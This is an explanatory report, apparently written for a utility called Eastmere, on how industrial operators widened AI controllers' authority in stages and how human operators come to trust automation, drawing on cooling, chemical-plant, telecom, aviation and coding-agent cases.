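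Every five minutes, the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discards combinations that break a safety limit and picks the one that should use the least energy. Google put eight safeguards around this process:

| Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | Eliminate actions in which the AI has low confidence |
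| Two-layer verification | Checks each action against the operators' limits in the cloud, then against the local control system's own limits |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the data centre in contact |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for violations of the safety limits |
| Automatic failover | Moves the system to a neutral state after a violation |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
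| Backup rules | Run the cooling conventionally when the AI is off |
| Human override | Lets operators overrule the AI or switch it off at any time |

Half of these concern leaving AI control safely and would be useful however accurate the AI was.

When Google gave the AI direct control, it also narrowed the range of settings the AI could use. Google accepted smaller energy savings in return for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range later. Eastmere could do the same by starting supervised action with setpoints of 120 to 123 volts instead of 119 to 124. On the normal line, every setting in that range would keep the last customer within the legal range of 114 to 126 volts.

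When direct control began, the cooling system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than it had historically, and nine months later it used about 30% less. The number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million in the same period, and Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the extra data. This is plausible, but a comparison with the past can't separate the AI's effect from that of milder weather, new equipment or a change in the servers' workload. The figures also leave out safety measures, such as how often the AI broke a limit or the local system rejected its commands.

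### Controlled trials in commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) compared a similar system with a conventional controller under fairer conditions. A team from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building management systems, ran the trials at a plant that cools several university buildings and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

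At each site, the AI and the conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days for three months. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover, so that one controller's settings would not affect the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The AI used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex. It stayed within operating limits, such as those on water temperature, about as often as the conventional controller did. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, so the AI might have saved more energy compared with an ordinary one.

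At one site, the savings grew over time, as they had at Google. Luo and colleagues suggest three possible causes: more training data, software fixes during the trial, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. Google's rise from 12% to 30% may have had a similar mix of causes. The AI saved least when the weather was hot and demand was high, probably because the equipment was running close to capacity, which left few choices.

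The new sites were difficult despite Google's earlier success. The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on their results, many of which the building managers had never had to write down precisely. Some limits contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted action, so it handed control back to the conventional system. The team relaxed other limits after noticing that the conventional system took useful actions the AI was not allowed to take. Eastmere should expect to revise its operating envelope in the same way, with a new hazard review each time it relaxes a limit.

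The old controller's records were also less useful than the researchers had expected. They covered less than a year, and the controller had kept many settings constant, so a model trained on them learned to ignore those settings. The researchers eventually trained the model only on data from periods when the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. A long record of conventional operation may therefore contain little information about actions the conventional system never took.

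Some features that suited cooling would be hard to accept on a power line. The AI used 5% of its decisions, about 14 a day, to try promising settings whose effects were uncertain. The researchers also retrained the model daily, so under Eastmere's rule that a new version restarts the count, no version would have had more than a day's experience.

The model also learned to compensate for faulty sensors. In one case, the water in the main pipe had to stay at or below 45°F, and a chiller's own sensor read 2°F too high. The model learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which kept the water within the limit. But if a technician had corrected the sensor overnight, the same setting would have made the water too warm the next morning.

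The conventional controller was in charge by default, and the AI could act only after the building's operator turned a switch. Software returned control to the conventional system if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. DeepMind and Trane could each turn the AI off if uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

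*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies this work as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. Within that limit, the experiments are stronger evidence of benefit than the figures from Google's data centres, because the researchers also measured energy use on nearby days without the AI.

### Yokogawa's distillation column

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, one such column extracts butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional automation couldn't manage two of the column's valves well when rain or temperature changes disturbed the process, so operators adjusted them by hand. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, and ENEOS Materials owns it now.

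The control-system maker Yokogawa and the plant gave an AI control of the two valves in stages. The AI trained in a simulator using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

| Date | Step | What the companies widened |
|---|---|---|
| From August 2020 | Training in a simulator, then checks against past and live data | Nothing yet |
| Before January 2022 | Operators enter the valve settings that the AI proposes | Authority, to recommendation |
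| January to February 2022 | The AI controls both valves for 35 days | Authority, to supervised action |
| April 2022 to March 2023 | The AI runs for almost a year | Time |
| March 2023 | ENEOS Materials formally adopts it | Permission, from trial to routine use |

According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers first checked whether the AI was stable on past data and what it did when problems had occurred. They then ran it on live data and checked whether product quality stayed within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. JSR assessed the system's safety and validity, so the vendor was not the only judge of its own product. However, both companies had an interest in success, and Japan's industry ministry subsidised the project.

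The plant kept its emergency shutdown devices and its interlocks, which prevent equipment from starting in unsafe conditions. Under its plan for an AI malfunction, staff could stop the AI and return to normal operation. For these two valves, that meant manual control, so the fallback depended on staff still being able to operate them by hand.

During the 35 days, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, which includes interviews with plant staff, presents this as early nervousness that later passed. The calls also suggest that some operators weren't sure they could stop the AI without asking. A plant should settle whether they can before it hands over control.

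The longer run covered a full year, in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, whereas the earlier one covered only five weeks of winter. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable control, good product quality and no problems. The AI also used 40% less steam to keep the liquid at the right level than operators had used under manual control. This figure compares the AI with earlier practice and covers only the steam used for that task. The AI and operators did not alternate days, and there was no outside assessor.

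Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the AI model changed after a maintenance shutdown. In its 2023 announcement, the company said the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown, and cited this as evidence of robustness. In the later account with the interviews, it said a new and more stable version began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. If the later account is right, the 35-day trial and the year-long run tested different versions, and the trial is weaker evidence about the model that ENEOS Materials adopted.

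A member of the plant's staff rated the AI 100% reliable. But 365 days without a failure are still consistent with an average of failures on about three days a year.

### Yokogawa's expansion to other plants

In all three accounts, the plant's managers hope to use the AI on other processes. In the interviews, they name polymerisation, the next stage in making rubber, and expect it to be difficult. None of the accounts reports that they have done so.

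The clearest expansion was at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents were controlling acid gas removal there. Yokogawa again trained the agents in a simulator and connected them to the plant's existing safety functions. It introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the process, until they controlled its core.

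In early results, use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gases, fell by 10% to 15%, and electricity use fell by about 5%. Operators also intervened much less. These figures are provisional because Yokogawa published them while a detailed evaluation was still under way. Nobody could have predicted them from the record at Yokkaichi, where one AI moved two valves on a distillation column. Evidence of how several agents interact in a different process had to come from the simulator and the phased introduction.

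In November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with built-in AI functions and support for AI control, according to its announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote for the French news site Le Fil IA, reports that the AI control function uses the same algorithm as the Yokkaichi trial and runs inside the controller that operates the plant's equipment. It also reports that Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. That number indicates the size of the possible market but not how many plants will let the AI control anything, and each plant that does will still need a model of its own process.

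### Honeywell and Borouge at Ruwais

The Honeywell agent corrected abnormal situations in a live plant at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, where the petrochemical company Borouge makes plastics. The companies ran trials in 2025 and announced in January 2026 that they had completed a proof of concept. Honeywell then turned the technology into a product, Experion Cognition, which recommends actions and carries some out automatically.

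The companies' announcements mix measurements, estimates and targets:

| Figure | What it is |
|---|---|
| Warnings 5 to 10 minutes before alarms, on average | A result from several pilots |
| Efficiency up to 20% higher, downtime 20% lower, operating costs up to 15% lower | Potential that the trial results "indicate" |
| $575 million of value in 2025 | A target for Borouge's whole AI and digital programme |

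*Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), the companies' January announcement, presents the figures as estimates of potential. "Up to 20%" is a maximum, so a gain of 2% would be consistent with it. Energy Connects' *Borouge completes AI proof of concept in Ruwais* omits the word "potential", and the figures read as if the trial had raised efficiency by 20%. A manager who saw only that report could easily put the number in a business case.

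The warning times come from Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International*. They are useful, but the article doesn't include the number of missed alarms or false warnings. They are also stronger evidence for a system that warns operators than for one that acts, because an AI could correctly predict high pressure eight minutes ahead and still cause harm by opening the wrong valve. The companies have not published how many abnormal situations the agent handled, how often its corrections worked or how often an operator had to step in.

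Ford, writing for Honeywell, argues that each step provides evidence for the next, from early warnings at a TotalEnergies refinery in Texas to closed-loop control at Ruwais. A good record of warnings is necessary for the next step, because a system that can't recognise an abnormal situation shouldn't try to correct one. But it isn't enough, because it doesn't show how well the system would correct the situations it recognises.

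Despite the product launch, Borouge's plan after the trial was only to demonstrate the technology further and assess opportunities to use it across its Ruwais plants. Honeywell expects the product to let each operator take responsibility for more of a plant and to help less experienced staff run it. If a customer uses it this way, the AI gains authority while the people supervising it have less time or less experience than those in the trial.

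### Level 4 claims in telecom networks

Telecom operators use a common autonomy scale from TM Forum, an industry association. It runs from Level 0 (fully manual) to Level 5 (fully autonomous). At Level 3, machines help people decide but still rely on human oversight, while at Level 4 the machines make decisions themselves.

Level 4 applies only to selected scenarios (Telecoms Tech News, *Level 4 autonomous networks explained*, 2026), whereas Level 5 applies to all. An operator that announces Level 4 has therefore reached it for a particular job, such as saving energy at radio masts, and may still run the rest of its network largely by hand.

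This explains why estimates of progress differ so much. An IBM consultant quoted in TM Forum's *DTW Ignite new AN level assessment service validates progress toward Level 4* said 6% of operators claimed Level 4 networks. Bain's *Accelerating autonomous networks* reports that 20% of the operators it surveyed had reached Level 4 or 5 in selected parts of their networks. TM Forum places the industry as a whole between levels 1.5 and 2.1, according to ovr.news' *TM Forum Tracks Telco Network Autonomy* (2026), which summarizes a May 2026 trade report. All three figures could be accurate, since they measure different things at different times.

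In November 2025, TM Forum presented 37 certificates for progress towards Level 4 network autonomy, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. In March 2026, TM Forum reported that more telecom operators were declaring and validating Level 4 in particular domains.

Operators can rate themselves with a TM Forum tool, which 45 had used by the time Bain published *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*. For a validated rating, an evaluator trained by TM Forum submits the assessment. A validated rating is better than an unsupported claim because evaluators apply common definitions, but the companies that have taken the training include IBM, which also advises telecom operators on becoming more autonomous. The scale describes how people and machines divide the work, not whether the network performs better. Bain and TM Forum were still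 working to link the levels to operators' financial and operational results.

The first Level 4 certificate, awarded to the Danish network company TDC NET, covered a narrow scenario in which Ericsson software manages the energy use of radio cells. The software had been running in the live network since May 2024 and cut the energy needed to transmit each gigabyte by about 5% in the part of the network it covered, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum*. The estimated saving for 2024 was 800 megawatt-hours.

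Here the companies had experience of live operation before they claimed the level, which is a sensible order. But the certificate is no evidence that TDC NET could let software repair faults without approval. A wrong energy-saving decision may slow some customers' data for a while, whereas a wrong repair can turn a local fault into a large outage. China Mobile has gone further and uses autonomous fault management in regions with 660 million subscribers, according to ovr.news. The subscriber count indicates the scale of the deployment, but an operator considering the same step would need to know how often the repairs failed or made a fault worse.

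### Research on closed-loop repair

Published research on automatic repair comes mostly from online services, which, like telecom networks, have many connected software components. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, 14 gave advice, six investigated faults with read-only access, and only two could act on the services they managed.

Researchers had tested none of the 22 at the intermediate level, where a person approves each action. This gap is significant because approval decisions would show which proposed repairs experienced engineers reject. The two systems that act, like Google's cooling system, seem to have gone past the stage that gives the most direct evidence of their mistakes.

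The evidence for Nissist and STRATUS is thin. Nissist carries out repairs from troubleshooting guides and passes anything its tools don't support to an engineer. Its developers tested it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS can undo its own actions if they make matters worse, but its developers tested it on benchmarks and not in a live service. This guarantee assumes that nothing else changes the system while STRATUS is working. Eastmere's crew broke a similar assumption when it moved 300 customers without updating the records.

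Zhao and colleagues found one system, Narya, whose developers ran a controlled comparison in real operation, over 15 months. Narya predicts failures in cloud computing and takes preventive action to protect the virtual machines that customers rent. It does not use a language model. The reviewers consider this evidence strong because Narya chooses from a small set of actions and its results are easy to measure.

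They also explain why evidence becomes scarcer as authority increases. To measure how often a system's actions do harm, a company has to let it act in a live service and accept some harm. Narya's developers kept the possible harm small by limiting its actions, which let them run the comparison for more than a year. Easier measurement is therefore another reason, besides lower risk, to begin with a narrow function.

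### How much each stage revealed about the next

| Case | What grew | Evidence before the step | What could limit the harm | Who reported the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | Authority, while the range of settings shrank | Recommendations that operators vetted | Local checks, backup rules and human override | Google and DeepMind |
| Commercial buildings | Sites and number of settings | Google's data centres and each site's own records | Return to the conventional controller | DeepMind, Google and Trane |
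| Yokkaichi | Authority, then time | Simulation, past data and proposals that operators entered | Interlocks, emergency shutdown and manual control | Yokogawa and the plant's owners |
| Fadhili | Site, process and number of agents | Yokkaichi and a new simulator | The plant's existing safety functions | Yokogawa and Aramco |
| Ruwais | Authority in a trial, then sale to other plants | Pilots that predicted alarms | Not described in detail | Honeywell and Borouge |
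| TDC NET | Recognised level for one function | Live operation since May 2024 | A narrow function | TDC NET and Ericsson, with TM Forum's validation |

In every case, the companies that built or used the system supplied the results. Luo and colleagues are no more independent than the others, but they describe their method and difficulties in enough detail for a reader to check the reasoning.

Each stage mainly showed how the AI performed in that stage, and how much it showed about the next depended on what changed between them. Running the system for longer changes the least, so the 35 days at Yokkaichi were good evidence of how it would perform over another few weeks of winter. They were weak evidence of how it would perform in August, and operators could only test that with the longer run.

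Each increase in an AI's authority removes some human judgement, so the usefulness of earlier evidence depends on what the person was doing. At Yokkaichi, operators entered the AI's proposed valve settings themselves before the AI took over. They could refuse any setting, but the column responded to the ones they entered, so engineers could see whether the AI corrected its own errors or made them worse. Engineers can't learn this from shadow mode, where the AI's proposals aren't carried out. For a slow process, this stage is worth the operators' time, and Eastmere's approval stage serves the same purpose.

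Evidence transferred least well between sites and functions. Luo and colleagues carried mostly know-how from their first building to the second, including a checklist of data problems that made preparation much quicker, but they still had to collect new data and write new limits. A telecom operator that moves from saving energy to repairing faults also needs new data and new limits.

The narrower range of 120 to 123 volts has a similar drawback for Eastmere. On the normal line, no setpoint in that range could cause an illegal voltage, so a year without one would be little evidence of how well the controller chooses within the wider range of 119 to 124 volts. Eastmere can get some of the missing evidence by having the controller also record the setpoint it would have chosen with the wider range. Engineers could then use the meter readings and the physical model to estimate the voltage each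 customer would have received at that setpoint.

These comparisons are easier to interpret when an operator changes one thing at a time. If Eastmere widened the range, added a second substation and installed a new model in the same month, and customers' voltages then got worse, its engineers would struggle to find the cause. Making the changes separately takes longer, especially if each has to run through a winter. A company that can't wait could at least keep one substation unchanged for comparison.

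### Expansions that nobody reports

None of these companies announced that it tried to expand an AI system's authority and gave up. Failed attempts have probably happened, but few people have a reason to publish them. A vendor doesn't advertise a customer who switched its product off, and the customer may not want to explain the money it spent. A project can also end quietly when a pilot finishes and nobody asks for the next stage.

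Public information is incomplete even for well-known successes. The survey that classed the building trials as field experiments does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it requires a public first-hand source that establishes how the controller works. Luo and colleagues, some of whom work for Google, describe their own algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres, but they do not give a full account of the data-centre controller. Outsiders who can't confirm the controller's basic method are unlikely to learn how often operators overrode it.

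The missing failures affect any estimate that relies on other companies' experience. Nine successes in nine attempts gave Eastmere an estimated 91% chance of success with its own installation, but that calculation assumed Eastmere had heard about every attempt. If nine more utilities had tried the same product and abandoned it, Eastmere would have seen the same brochures, but the full record would be nine successes in 18, and the same method would give a chance of 10 in 20, or 50%.

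A buyer can partly correct for this by asking for information that vendors don't volunteer. Eastmere should request a list of every site where the product has controlled equipment, including those that later reduced its authority or turned it off, and choose for itself which ones to call. It should ask each site what share of the time the AI was in control, how often operators or software took control back, and which planned extensions never happened. If the vendor refuses to provide the list, Eastmere should give the published successes little weight and rely on its own trial.

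## How operators come to trust automation

Companies often defend staged expansion by saying it gives operators time to trust the system. At Yokkaichi, some operators were nervous about the AI at first, but the plant then used it to run its column for almost a year. The operators may have grown confident because the AI controlled the valves well, or they may just have got used to it. A manager deciding on the next stage needs to know which happened, because people can get used to a bad controller too.

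### Performance, process and purpose

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later research builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator who fully understood the voltage controller and had time to check every command would hardly need to trust it.

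Lee and See group the information that supports trust under performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

| Basis of trust | An Eastmere operator's reason to trust the controller | How the reason could mislead her |
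|---|---|---|
| Performance | It kept voltages legal every evening this winter | The winter had no ice storm |
| Process | It raises the setpoint before evening demand, as she would | It uses a network map that may be out of date |
| Purpose | Engineers built it to keep customers' voltages legal | Managers have started using it to reduce energy losses |

Trust that has only one basis tends to be fragile. An operator who knows only that the controller has worked well can't interpret its first failure. If she also knows that it depends on the far-end meter, she can trace the failure to a faulty meter and keep relying on the controller where the meters are sound.

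Operators in one field study that Lee and See describe came to trust automation in the order researchers had expected, moving from trial and error to an understanding of the technology and then to faith. In a later experiment, participants who had read a description of the automation's purpose went in the reverse order, starting with faith before they had seen much of its performance. A utility that introduces a controller with a training day should therefore expect operators to have some trust in it before they have seen how it performs.

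### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See divide poorly calibrated trust into overtrust, which exceeds the automation's capabilities, and distrust, which falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills distrusted and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

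An operator's trust can be right on average and still be of little use. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between good and bad automation, and "specificity" for how far it varies by function and over time. An operator who trusts Eastmere's controller equally on a calm night and in a storm has low specificity, even if her trust matches the controller's average performance over the year. Staged expansion needs high specificity, because a controller's good record on voltage settings should not lead operators to trust it with feeder switching.

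Some evidence suggests that experienced people can judge similar technologies separately. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which pilots worked with several drones, some of them unreliable. Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, told PsyPost they found no evidence that bad experiences with one technology spoiled the pilots' view of similar ones, but said the result needs replication. Separate judgements aren't always right, however. If ten substations run the same model and it mishandles a frozen meter at one, operators should trust it less at the other nine.

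### Why surveys are not enough

Trust is an attitude that does not always match an operator's behaviour, including how much she relies on automation. Lee and See list several factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance, including workload, lack of time and the operator's confidence in her own ability. An operator may approve a proposal she distrusts because she is too busy to check it. What people say they prefer can also be a poor guide to what they use. In research that Lee and See cite, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused.

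Suppose Eastmere surveys its operators in the first and sixth months of the approval stage and also records what they do:

| Measure | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| Proposals approved | 90% | 98% |
| Typical time to decide | 45 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Planted errors rejected in a simulator, out of 100 | 80 | 55 |
| Proposals that engineers later judged sound | 99% | 99% |

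The operators now miss 45 of every 100 planted errors, up from 20, and the controller is no more reliable than it was. Even so, their average trust has become better calibrated, because their approval rate has risen from 90% to 98%, which is closer to the share of sound proposals. A manager who saw only the survey would conclude that the operators were ready for the next step.

The survey can't justify an expansion because it measures operators' trust, and the decision depends mainly on the controller. It can still help find problems. A low rating from one experienced operator may mean she knows of a meter that sticks in frost, so Eastmere should ask for reasons as well as scores.

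The timing of trust surveys also matters. In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) asked people to rate their trust repeatedly while they worked with a robot whose reliability dropped at different times. Questionnaires at the end of a run did not show the trust people had lost after an early drop. A single survey at the end of Eastmere's pilot could similarly hide a bad first month. The study also found that feedback about the robot's confidence changed how people divided control with it, independently of their trust.

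### F-16 pilots and the system that takes the controls

Some of the most useful field evidence comes from fighter pilots. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and hands control back. It is meant for pilots who have passed out under high g-forces or lost their sense of the aircraft's position. Pilots can switch it off, so it protects only those who leave it on. Developers were working on it by 1983 at the latest. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from an association of air safety investigators, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots despite the system's potential to save their lives.

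Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and then interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots trusted the system, Auto-GCAS, mainly because it avoided false alarms, which here meant taking over when the pilot saw no need. Its designers had ranked their goals accordingly, with doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third.

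To find out which automatic pull-ups pilots would consider unnecessary, the developers had them fly towards the ground in varying conditions and pull up when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The results gave the developers a "nuisance budget", the time between the point where pilots would no longer object to an automatic pull-up and the last moment when one could still clear the ground. If pilots stopped objecting 1.5 seconds before that last moment, for example, the software would have 1.5 seconds in which to act.

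The test pilots gave other reasons. They had seen the system work in flight tests. Two arrows on the display came together as an activation approached, so it did not surprise them. They had also learned the manoeuvre itself, a wings-level pull-up at 5 g, in training. However, test pilots know a new system far better than ordinary pilots do, and the reasons people give in interviews may differ from what changed their behaviour.

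The Air Force introduced the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) across its fleet in September 2014. According to *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015), researchers then planned to study operational pilots for four years, beginning with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first year of interviews. Pilots generally received the system well and, in the researchers' judgement, trusted it appropriately. Their trust changed with their experience and with reports of lives saved. Many of the influences on trust would be familiar in a control room. For instance, pilots kept a healthy scepticism and attributed faults to hardware.

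Operators can be right to blame hardware for an error and still judge the software too leniently. If Eastmere's operators blame a faulty meter for a bad setpoint, they may overlook that the controller should have detected the fault.

Ho and colleagues also found that the display cue might change how pilots fly. Lyons and colleagues had worried about this, because a pilot who can see exactly how close he is to an automatic rescue may take more risks. Similarly, an operator at Eastmere could stop looking for illegal setpoints because she knows that software will reject them, and the safeguard would then add less safety than its designers calculated.

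### Stories of pilots saved

In February 2015, news reports credited Auto-GCAS with its first save, of an F-16 over Syria. *Automation saves another pilot*, published by the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), reported that the system had saved four lives by September 2016. The public could watch declassified cockpit footage of one of the saves. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes how the trainee pilot, who had lost consciousness in the air, visited the squadron that had tested the system.

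A confirmed save is strong evidence that the system can work in a real emergency, which an opinion survey can't provide. But pilots can't calculate a success rate from four saves alone. They would also need to know how often the system failed to act and how often it acted needlessly, and those events are less interesting to retell.

Stories about a system can even outweigh people's own experience of it. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, unless they had heard gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were. When Eastmere tells its staff about an evening when the controller prevented low voltage, it should also tell them how many needless changes the controller made that month.

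Eastmere could also borrow the idea of a nuisance budget. In a simulator, operators would raise the voltage by hand before an evening peak while engineers recorded when they acted. If operators usually acted 20 minutes ahead and the controller acts 90 minutes ahead, they will probably see its actions as meddling, even when its forecasts are right. Engineers could make the controller wait or display its reason. But they shouldn't base the timing only on what operators find comfortable, because a later change leaves less time to correct a mistake.

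### False alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers seem to tolerate many more false alarms than the test pilots would. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft on conflicting paths. About 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. If false alerts teach people to ignore warnings, controllers at the centres with the highest share of false alerts should have missed more true alerts or responded to them later.

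Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that frequent false alerts led air traffic controllers to ignore true alerts or respond to them more slowly. Centres with more false alerts also had more unanswered alerts, but the data did not show that the unanswered alerts were true ones. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, because they had already seen the conflict themselves.

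The alert gave these controllers a second opinion, and a false one took little more than a glance to check. When Auto-GCAS acts needlessly, it briefly takes control of the aircraft from the pilot. Operators who tolerate needless recommendations may therefore object strongly once the same software carries them out. The result also depends on the controllers having followed the traffic closely, and a supervisor whose attention has drifted would be less likely to tell true alerts from false ones.

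### How users of a coding agent change their habits

Software developers now give AI agents permission to act every day, and their tools record what they do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on users of its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks for approval before each action but can be set to proceed without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

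Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Users have little reason to interrupt when they approve every action, but they have to step in if they let the agent run and it goes wrong.

This is encouraging for a utility that wants to move from approval to supervised action, since it suggests that people can stop approving each action and still keep control. But these users chose their own level of autonomy. Those who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the share of automatic approval among those who remained. Anthropic also notes that manual approval is the default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings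 to their preferences as they learn what the agent can do. And an interruption isn't necessarily a sign of careful oversight. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Reliance can also grow faster than the system improves. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest turns, the top one in 1,000, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone caused it and suggests that heavy users were building trust and trying more ambitious tasks. It suggests that the product was also improving, but the figures can't separate these causes.

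*SWE-chat* (2026) provides a partial check on Anthropic's findings, using coding sessions from outside Anthropic's data. Users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, a rate that was stable over time. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's findings, because a stable rate across all users could hide changes as each person gains experience. Users also corrected the agent after about 46% of prompts, and this share was much the same whether they shared the coding with the agent or left it all to the agent.

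Yet the amount of correction did not predict how safe the code was. Sessions in which people left all the coding to the agent introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when they shared the work and 0.12 when people wrote the code alone. Users who relied on the agent completely were still active, but apparently not in a way that caught these faults. A utility could likewise be wrong to count operators' interventions as proof of good supervision.

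Approval doesn't prove trust either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand. At Eastmere, a rising approval rate could likewise mean that operators are tired. In 59% of answers to a question about giving agents more autonomy, developers wanted agents that people could limit, observe or reverse. One developer wanted to decide what the agent could access or change "without having to supervise every action". That is close to an operating envelope, and it suggests that people will accept more autonomy because of the limits around a system as well as the system's record.

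This evidence may not carry over fully to running a plant, because the work differs from coding. Developers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, and they choose their own tasks and settings. A control-room operator can't undo a voltage disturbance after it happens, and her employer decides how much authority the controller has. Anthropic warns that its findings may not apply outside coding. The findings show that habits of supervision change over hundreds of sessions. A utility should expect change too, but its direction and speed could be different.

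### Early failures and recovery in the laboratory

Unlike field studies, laboratory experiments can control when a system fails. In two driving-simulator experiments, *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) measured people's trust repeatedly during an automated drive. Trust rose over the first stretch without problems, fell after a malfunction and recovered as the drive continued without further errors. Trust did not fall among participants who had been clearly told about the system's limits beforehand. Eastmere could likewise tell operators before the first winter which faults to expect, such as a bad forecast when a factory closes.

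Operators' trust in automation can recover after a few weeks without a failure, even if the underlying fault is still there. Recovery is welcome if the fault was a rare accident or engineers have fixed it, but it is a mistake if the fault remains. Operators should hear what caused a failure and whether anyone has corrected it, so that their trust doesn't recover merely because time has passed.

Seeing an automated system fail may not change how people behave. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided 26 people to a meeting room, and did it badly for half of them. Minutes later, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot. The sample was small and the participants had no evacuation training, but operators in a storm also face stress and time pressure. A utility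 therefore can't assume that staff who have seen a controller fail will override it in a later emergency.

People who are inclined to trust automation may be better at catching its failures. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how well a system works. This was one unexpected result, but it is a reason not to choose supervisors by how suspicious they are of machines.

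People also rely more on an imperfect system if they can change its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to forecast students' percentile ranks on a standardised test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, and learned that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Of those who would have to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points.

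In a second experiment, 47% of participants chose to use a model when they couldn't change its output. About 70% chose it when they could adjust the output, and a limit of 2 points worked about as well as a limit of 10. Eastmere could let operators adjust each proposal by one step of 0.75 volts within the envelope. The adjustments would also be informative, because an operator who lowers every evening proposal may know about something the controller doesn't account for.

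However, an adjustment of 2 points hardly changes a forecast that is typically wrong by 17.5. Participants became much more willing to rely on a model that was almost as inaccurate as before. The same offer would presumably make people more willing to use a bad controller, so a utility should make it only after testing the controller.

All these experiments lasted hours at most, and few participants did the task professionally. Lee and See advise caution in applying laboratory findings to real operations, where trust also comes from procedures, colleagues' experience and years of practice. In one study they cite, pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, probably because they were used to it.

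### The shortage of evidence from control rooms

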